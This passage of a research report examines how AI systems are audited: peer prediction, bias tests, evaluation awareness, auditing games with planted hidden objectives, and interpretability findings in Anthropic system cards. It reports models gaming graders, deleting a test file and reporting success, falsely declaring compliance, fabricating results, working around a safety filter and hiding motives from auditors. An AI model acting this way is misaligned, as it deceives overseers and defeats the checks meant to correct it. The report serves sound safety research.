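4. The first model's score is the logarithm of the new estimate divided by the old one. If its answer raises the estimate from 30% to 60%, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the estimate falls to 15%, it scores −0.69.
5. The judge repeats this for every pair of models.

One proof shows that a model cannot expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, provided that all the models and the judge start from the same beliefs. A second proof relaxes that condition if the groups of models and judges are large and varied. Neither proof covers models that collude.

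In experiments, judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold, but its reliability varied by subject. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. In one test with four copies of the same model, the judge gave higher scores to the deceivers once the researchers had told two or more of the four to deceive. A smaller judge did better, so that failure is not inevitable, but it is a warning for a company that would have to check a powerful model with others from the same family. Even at its best, the method ranks models, and a high score does not prove that a particular answer is true.

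### The same CV under two names

Social scientists test for discrimination by sending employers job applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and counting the replies to each version. This paired-input test also works on software, and it avoids the problem of selective labels. The tester only has to assume that the attribute should make no difference.

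Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 language models. They made up pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate in 24,024 pairs.

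Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers can show an effect of names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. If names had no influence, the two counts would be about equal. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points economists had measured among large US employers. The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black-named candidates.

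These figures apply to a bare instruction to act as a hiring manager, and commercial hiring software may behave differently. The results also depend on how the tester asks. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names that suggested four ethnic groups. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. When a model ranked four candidates side by side, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any ethnic difference they measured.

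A paired-input test covers only the attribute the tester changes. The health-risk score that favoured White patients did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have revealed its bias.

### Consistently wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including those that compare its answers to a question and its opposite, or to a question and a reworded version. New York's DNA program, FST, applied its undocumented rule the same way each time, so running a sample through it twice would not have exposed the rule.

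Making a system more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate, either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of repairing contradictory forecasts from a system based on GPT-5.1. Using a language model with no special training for the job removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them, left some contradictions in place but improved the score by 9%, the most of any method.

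Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many errors consistency checks miss. They asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and company accounts, then reworded, translated or rearranged each question and asked again. The questions came with official answers, so the researchers could count the errors both among answers that stayed the same and among those that changed.

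| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers mostly agreed across versions | 19,579 | 1,213 | 6% |
| Answers varied | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |

An unsteady answer was therefore a useful warning, but 60% of all the errors were in the top row, where a tester without the official answers would have seen nothing wrong. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only the steady answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Adding a second model would not have helped much, because the two models were steadily wrong on the same items about three and a half times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated.

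### Cars that recognised the test

All these tests assume that a system gives testers the same answers it would give anyone else. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption. They passed US regulators' laboratory tests, which measured exhaust gases while the car ran on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds.

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work, hoping to show that diesels could be clean. A BMW mostly stayed within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. Two Volkswagens had passed the laboratory test on rollers, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

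The university published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models, the company admitted that its software detected emissions tests. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

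In 2017, security researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California, San Diego, published a detailed analysis of the firmware, the code that runs on the engine's control computer. The code compared the distance the car had travelled at each moment with the official test schedules. It kept emissions low while the two matched and switched to settings that let more pollution through when they didn't. The researchers then wrote a program to look for this kind of code, and it flagged more than 400 of about 900 versions of the firmware.

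The road measurements revealed the fault without anyone reading the code. They were in effect a paired test, comparing the same car in two settings. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed it. By reading the firmware, the researchers learned how the cheating worked and could look for it in hundreds of other versions without driving any cars.

### When a language model recognises a test

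Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be under test. Volkswagen's code was deliberately written to detect tests, but a language model could learn to tell tests from real use during training. To find out whether a model would blackmail someone or sabotage a project, for example, testers usually invent a company, fill it with fake emails and watch what the model does. If the model recognises that the company is invented and behaves differently as a result, the test is a poor guide to how it would behave in a real one.

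The engineers in the Volkswagen case could take the car out of test conditions by driving it on a public road. Someone who invents a dangerous situation for a language model is still testing it, however realistic the emails are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work by Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that models may inevitably recognize some tests. Many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so a model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test.

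Disguising a test can help in simpler cases. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests had been for. When a request had compared identical applications, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications varied in quality, as they would in real life, the models did so 2% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether recognizing a test had changed any answers, because the models had ranked candidates equally whenever they were identical or differed only in a hobby.

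Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which this had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Recognition may also change behaviour for the worse, as Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after deciding that it was in a simulation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

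## Do auditors who can read a model's internals find faults planted for them?

A language model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. Its activations might still reveal a fault, but auditors who find nothing in them cannot tell whether the model is sound or they missed a fault. Researchers therefore train a known fault into a model and ask auditors to look for it without telling them what it is. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misbehaviour arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and other causes are hard to rule out. New York's crime laboratory dealt with a similar problem by making its own mixtures of DNA from known people.

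### A model that plays to its grader

People cannot rate every answer a chatbot gives in training, so developers use a second model, called a reward model, to imitate their ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, described how they planted this fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models:

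1. They trained the model on invented documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, which reported that reward models make 52 particular errors. According to the documents, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate and mark down answers that advise seeing a doctor.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using example answers and then rewards from a simulated reward model that really made those errors.
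3. They trained it to hide what it was doing. One of the 47 errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that such errors affect a chatbot's behaviour. The training also included prompts designed to draw out a confession.
4. They tested it on the five errors they had held back, and it exploited those too. It also exploited new errors that it had only just read about in a news article.

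The last step let the researchers check whether the model had the fault they meant to plant. A model that had only learned 47 separate behaviours would not be expected to show five more. As Anthropic noted in its summary of the work, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the 52 behaviours are linked only by the claim that reward models like them.

### What the auditors could see

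Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and a large sample of its training data, including 4.5 million text sequences, one in 10,000 of which came from the invented documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The model had an odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace this habit to the reward-model errors and name more than 90% of those errors.

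Two of the teams could use sparse autoencoders. A neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons tells a reader little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rebuilds the model's activations from a few of them at a time:

activation ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the fixed pattern for one feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. For any word, nearly all the *f*s are zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Marks and colleagues used an autoencoder with a million features for their later analysis. The features come without names, so to work out what one stands for, a person looks up the training texts that activate it most. The method therefore depends on training data as well as on the model's internals.

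### Four teams, three answers

The decisive step in each successful audit was finding the invented documents. The team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

| Team | Access | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours | What led to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights, data, autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | An autoencoder feature |
| 2 | Weights, data, autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Trick prompts and autoencoder features |
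| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Trick prompts, then keyword search |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Not found in 14+ | 70+ | |

Team 1's winner gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features that were active at the full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. This took 90 minutes, but that time makes Team 1 look faster than it should, because it is the best individual time in a larger group. The organisers had planned a single team with autoencoders, but this researcher, in New York, found the answer before most of the Californian members were awake, and the organisers split the team afterwards.

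Team 2 first listed the model's strange habits, then found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to show one of them. Related features led the team to 44 training chats in which the organisers had accidentally left a label for the model's private notes. The team used that label to get more information from the model, then wrote a prompt listing the habits it had found. The eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward-model errors.

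Team 3 relied on prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. One opening imitated private notes and broke off at "I should remember not to mention". Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study of their errors, a study that existed only in the invented documents. The team was already planning to search for the study, but it reached the documents slightly sooner by searching for a fictional person whose name the document generator had overused.

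Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the team named fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It could not rule out, for example, that someone had trained each behaviour directly into the model. The task was possible without the data, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail when asked about it by name.

### How much did the autoencoders contribute?

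Team 1's win may not be evidence that an autoencoder can extract knowledge a model is hiding, as Marks and colleagues first thought. They later ran a semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query, using Team 1's sentence as the query and a small open model to compare meanings. One of the invented documents came 20th. The search didn't use the audited model, so it could not have revealed anything that model was hiding. The autoencoder feature may likewise have been active only because the sentence and the documents were both about AI misbehaviour.

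The autoencoder did better on examples of the behaviour itself. Searching the data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette returns other recipes, but when the model writes such a recipe, features about cooking are active and so are features about reward-model errors. Two of these features were also active in more than 90% of ordinary chats at the start of the model's turn. This is better evidence for reading internals, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

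Access to the training data made a clearer difference than access to the weights. All the successful teams found the documents in the data, and the only team without it, Team 4, failed. Team 4 also lacked the weights, so its failure alone doesn't show which kind of access mattered. But Team 3 succeeded using the weights only to generate text.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents to plant the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the resulting model was harder to interrogate. In a follow-up to the original game, researchers had the model complete a description of "the assistant" instead of chatting, and 11.4% of its replies revealed the errors. On the replica, this technique and automated interrogation both had success rates near zero.

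A ready-made autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents had one feature that was active both when the model exploited several quite different errors and when it processed those documents. In the original Llama, however, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who looked it up there might have passed over it. The researchers ran no auditing game on the replica and do not know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

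### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software can repeat it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic reported that one of its automated agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*, planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of praising only Anthropic's researchers.

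Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example chats that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used examples of the model deflecting questions, and the tougher one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of hiding gave 56 models. The training to hide was needed because, as they reported in their March 2026 announcement, models without it confessed on about 51% of test prompts when the behaviour was planted with documents and about 9% when it was planted with chats. They later found that a data error had taught many of the KTO models to write the user's replies as well as their own. They retrained those models and reran the experiments, and the success rates below are the corrected ones.

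The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on each target model, for a total of 896 per tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
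| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Steering adds a pattern to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. The logit lens converts activations partway through the network into the words they would predict, and an activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. How useful the white-box tools were depended on how the researchers had made the target model.

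| Behaviour planted with | Training to hide it | Average effect of a white-box tool on the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Chats | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Chats | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The tools averaged in the top row varied widely in their effect. Honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 points, so the other four must have raised it by about 11 on average. The best black-box tool still reached 86.6% on the same models. On the models in the bottom row, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. The same behaviour could therefore be easy or hard to find depending on how it was planted.

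### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the investigator, by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that scored well on this test often failed to improve the investigation, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. This technique reliably revealed some behaviours with a helper, but without one the agent succeeded on them in only about 15% of runs. Other tools misled it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent investigated these false admissions. It also missed clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder's list for that model included a feature about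 the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

The gap may be due as much to the investigator as to the tools, and a more capable agent might use the same output better. Scoring by ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor of a real model would have no answer key and would still have to work out which of ten suspicions, if any, was right.

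The best case for autoencoders was a model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. But the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models that included this one, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar faults.

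### The case for internals when a model conceals its fault

Supporters of internal methods can reply that these experiments were too easy for black-box tools, which work well when a model's outputs reveal signs of the fault. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, five black-box techniques failed to detect a planted loyalty in any of the trained models, even when the auditor knew what condition activated it. Automated auditing conversations did no better. The techniques worked only when the auditor knew more than the activation condition, so an auditor without prior knowledge would have passed every model. The experiment shows a limit of black-box auditing, but it would support internal methods only if a white-box audit of the same models succeeded.

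White-box tools have also improved. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better version of honesty steering raised the discovery rate on AuditBench's document-trained models to between 83% and 91%. In the same comparison, the rate was 35% to 39% with the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. AuditBench's poor result for honesty steering therefore applies only to one version of the tool. The new version is roughly level with the best black-box tool on those models, though the figures come from separate experiments. It has not yet been shown to work on the models whose faults were planted with chats, which were harder for every tool.

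In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested a method that turns a model's activations into written explanations. They checked whether the explanations could reveal knowledge the model had not stated, or show when it was making something up without saying so. Their changes to the method improved the results and reduced the number of false claims in the explanations, but training it for longer made it worse at some of the auditing tasks.

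Hubinger wants to see faults that only internal methods can detect. The 2025 game did not provide one, because Team 3 found the planted fault with prompts and a search. The sandbagging game later that year does not settle the question either. It had only ten models and one team of auditors, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that the auditors tried autoencoders and several other promising white-box techniques only after they had learned the answers.

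### Planted faults may be too easy to find

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) raises the most direct doubt about these tests. Its researchers took 33 models with planted behaviours and subtracted each original model's activations from those of its altered version while both read unrelated text. The difference often revealed the subject of the extra training, and an agent that could see it did much better than agents limited to black-box methods. The researchers consider this signal artificially strong because ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and goals, which would leave weaker and more scattered traces. They advise anyone planting a fault to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents raised the same worry.

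The 2025 game has a related weakness, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge. The invented documents stated the hidden objective outright. A model that learned to exploit its graders in ordinary training might never have read a description of the habit, so auditors searching its training data might find nothing obvious.

### Or too hard

Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that hide the fault from the tools. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models that earlier researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as one for deciding whether someone should buy a car. The earlier training had taught the models to answer only yes or no. Their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and some could no longer explain a decision at all. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method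 that compares better and worse answers. The logit lens tended to recover the rule better in models that regained more of their general ability.

They found the same pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of how training methods affect what interpretability tools can find. The logit lens did better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The pattern also held in medical models they built with planted biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. These are correlations, and the clearest ones concern a single tool. But they mean that when a white-box tool fails to find a planted fault, the reason may be how the fault was planted.

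A benchmark may list a planted behaviour that the model seldom shows, in which case an auditor who finds nothing may have made no mistake. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen3-14B, against a standard fixed beforehand. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The paper's own method, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, all of which met the less demanding standard of showing their planted behaviour more often than the original model did.

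Careful design can remove some of these problems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws in models that predict patients' risks. The researchers added each flaw inside the tool the auditor used to query the model, and checked that all 32 models gave answers in the same format with and without a flaw, so the auditor could find a flaw only by its effect on the predictions. This is harder to do with a language model, because planting a behaviour usually means changing the weights that a white-box auditor then reads.

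Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses on its own models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. Including harmless models was an improvement on AuditBench, where every target had a fault and false alarms were not penalized. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

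## What has reading internals shown about released models, and how can the reading be checked?

Anthropic reads the activations of models it is about to release and publishes the findings in their system cards. Unlike auditors looking for a planted fault, it has no known answers to check its findings against. The company builds the tools, picks the transcripts and writes the reports, and nobody can repeat the work without the model's weights, so these findings are self-reports. Outsiders can at least examine the documentation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces one such review, in which a Norwegian research centre compared one card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's. The review looked at how transparent and verifiable the cards were and did not test the models.

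### Signs that a model noticed the test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, relies heavily on a sparse autoencoder and an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words, like the activation oracle in AuditBench. Anthropic built the verbaliser from an earlier version of the same model. The company warns that the verbaliser can invent details, so it counts a concept as real only when the concept recurs in the descriptions, preferably at several points in the text.

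Anthropic used the verbaliser to look for unstated evaluation awareness, where a model takes a conversation for a test without saying so. In Anthropic's main behavioural test, an investigator model runs about 2,300 sessions with the model under test in invented scenarios, such as a chance to help with a crime or to resist being shut down. The researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. They then applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the tested model's turns, where it often stores information about what it is going to write, and graded the descriptions for signs of this awareness.

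| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
| --- | --- |
| Single turns in the tests | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Separate conversations in the tests | About 29% |
| Whole test sessions | More than half |
| Single turns in Anthropic's internal coding sessions | About 0.3% |

In most of the 7.6% of turns, the model wrote nothing about a test. Anthropic's summary describes the 29% as a share of transcripts, but the figure matches the count of separate conversations. The share is higher for larger units of text because one suspicious turn is enough to count the whole unit. Some sessions also include a "debrief" in which the investigator talks openly about evaluation, which probably inflates the third row. Comparing the 29% with a figure for another model requires knowing which unit the other developer counted.

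In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser described the exchange as "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes". In another, a credit union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts while updating an account. The model gently offered crisis-line numbers and wrote about the customer as a real person, while the verbaliser described an assistant being graded against a rubric.

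The measurement could also go wrong because the verbaliser is itself a language model. A request for uranium would look like a test to almost any reader, so the verbaliser might infer a test from the activation's contents even if the model under test had not inferred this. The coding sessions in the bottom row are a useful check on false alarms, since nobody was testing the model there, but they don't rule out this error because ordinary coding looks nothing like a test. Anthropic concedes that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

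Anthropic also tried a probe like the one that detected the sleeper agents, but the probe's results agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. Both methods flagged all four examples that Anthropic published, including the two above, so these are among the verbaliser's best-supported results.

### What changed when Anthropic suppressed the signal

Anthropic considers 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. It doesn't say what share would have been too high. A better argument is that recognising a test seems to have changed the model's behaviour only a little. Scenarios that produced a lot of unstated awareness did not lead to obviously different scores. The researchers also ran an experiment on an early version of the model:

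1. They wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that one described an agent who recognises that it is being tested.
2. They took the difference in activations between the two sets as a direction, *v*, as in the sleeper-agent probe.
3. They scaled *v* to about the size of a typical activation in the middle of the network.
4. While the model went through the behavioural tests, they replaced each activation *a* with *a* − 0.1*v*. Pushing much harder made the model's answers strange.
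5. They did the same with directions for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed, and with random directions as a control.

The control matters because any interference with a network's activations could make it behave worse. Suppressing the three directions made the model mention tests less often, which is some evidence that they represented what the researchers intended. It also made the model misbehave moderately more, mostly by cooperating with users who wanted to cause harm, with smaller increases in obeying harmful operator instructions and deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects or none that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Even with the three directions suppressed, the model behaved better than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did without any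 interference.

Like the road test of the Volkswagens, the experiment compares the same system with and without a sign that it is being tested. It suggests that ordinary test scores made this model look somewhat safer than it was. The suppression was partial, so the true difference could be larger. It could also be smaller, because the suppressed direction may represent related ideas, such as suspicion in general. Suppressing it could then make the model help more users with bad intentions for a reason unrelated to the test.

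### Signs that accompanied rule-breaking

Anthropic's staff noticed a few dozen significant incidents while using the model internally, nearly all involving early versions. The researchers examined some of these, along with episodes from training, to see what had been active inside the model at the time.

In one episode, a model was working on an estimate and had been told not to read the database records that held the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked number and widened the uncertainty range around it to avoid suspicion, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The written reasoning revealed the concealment but left open whether the model had gone looking for the answer. Judging by the activations, the search was probably an accident. No worrying features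 were active when the model wrote it, and features for cheating became strongly active only once the answer appeared.

In one training episode, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and put a line at the top of its program declaring that it had not. Its reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser's output described the line as a "compliance marker" meant for possible checkers. In another episode, the model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. Its repair broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's output showed signs of concern about grading in about a tenth of the text.

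Someone reading the logs could have found the misconduct in all three cases, because the leaked answer, the false declaration and the missing file were visible in them. The activations provided evidence about motive, as the agents' chains of thought did in the 2026 incidents, and they may also do so when the written reasoning leaves the motive out. Anthropic did not test whether the unstated thoughts about graders affected what the model did.

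The two tools did not always agree. In the deleted-test case, the autoencoder had no active feature for graders. Anthropic accepted the verbaliser's account and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. That is plausible, but nobody had an independent record to show which tool was right. In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a program. The model accepted that the filter was right, then wrote the program so that a user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and breaking policy were active, while the verbaliser described a model that considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by interpreting the features as a sign that the model was getting round a check, not that it thought this was wrong.

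When researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe code while a model was searching for passwords, the model stopped and refused to go on. When they weakened the feature, the model also stopped searching, but because the idea no longer came up, and it did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, strengthening a feature a little made bad behaviour more common, and strengthening it a lot made it rarer. The feature seems to carry both the idea of the act and a sense that the act is bad, so an auditor who finds it active cannot tell from that alone whether it is pushing the model forward or holding it back.

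Reading internals also did not explain why cheating on tasks and overeagerness had become more common during the later stages of training, because the researchers could not trace the change to particular features. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for key phrases or commands, and found examples that had rewarded the behaviour directly.

### From single cases to routine monitoring

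Anthropic also used features to search training transcripts in bulk. It chose features for concepts like deception and reward hacking, and flagged any transcript in which one of them was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading a story about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never used the features as a training signal. That restriction is sensible because training a model against a detector could teach it to avoid the detector.

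By September the method had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts using a natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool Bazzani and Mossing tested, and looked for places where the tool's explanation of an activation differed from what the model had written.

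One such place was a coding conversation in which the model had no way to run programs. It wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a game and told the user that in its runs the second "wins decisively". The explanation at that point was that the model was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". An auditor can confirm from the transcript that no runs took place, but only the activations bear on whether the model was confused or knowingly made them up.

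The investigator also found cases in which the model seemed to think it was in a fake environment, being tested on whether it would refuse a harmful request, and complied anyway. In other cases it seemed to recognise a test and behaved well. Anthropic judged that the findings were consistent with those from earlier models and did not point to serious misalignment. But Anthropic took the transcripts from those its monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. The findings therefore cannot show whether evaluation awareness had become more common since April, and percentages based on them would reveal little about the model's ordinary conduct.

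Claude was also reading Claude, which raises the worry about a system checking its own work. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that another copy of Claude was responsible, the first clear bias of this kind since Claude Opus 4.7. A bias that small is unlikely to hide a serious fault, but the test measured only the effect of being told who wrote the text. It would not detect blind spots that the reader shares with the model it is reading.

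### Did any reading change a release or a risk rating?

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, for defensive security work, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company notes that its safety policy did not require this restriction. White-box work did play a part in an earlier decision about letting staff use the model as an agent. Anthropic first held the model back for 24 hours of checks, which included running the behavioural test with evaluation awareness suppressed. The reviewers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, by monitoring internal use of the model.

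Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated it very low for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after correcting a summary that had mistakenly called it low. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that rating for Fable 5 and reported no new concerning properties in Opus 5, but the rating rose in September.

| System card | Models | Alignment risk | Reason Anthropic gave |
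| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Greater abilities, used with less supervision |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low | |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | Greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber evaluations |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Low | No change from the August risk report |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low | |

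Anthropic had found its own incidents by searching transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the new rating three weeks later. Judging by this record, white-box findings have led Anthropic to change how it trains its models, but they did not lead to the one restricted release or the one raised rating.

A sceptic could say that the findings mostly serve as reassurance, and a defender could answer that a reading that shows nothing alarming should not change a rating. To judge who is right, outsiders would need to know in advance what finding would raise the rating, and Anthropic does not appear to have specified one. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the November rating but complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel.

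Evaluation awareness has meanwhile become harder to ignore. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that the company expects the problem to grow and found Mythos 5.2 better than its predecessors at acting covertly in several tests, especially when monitors could not see its reasoning.

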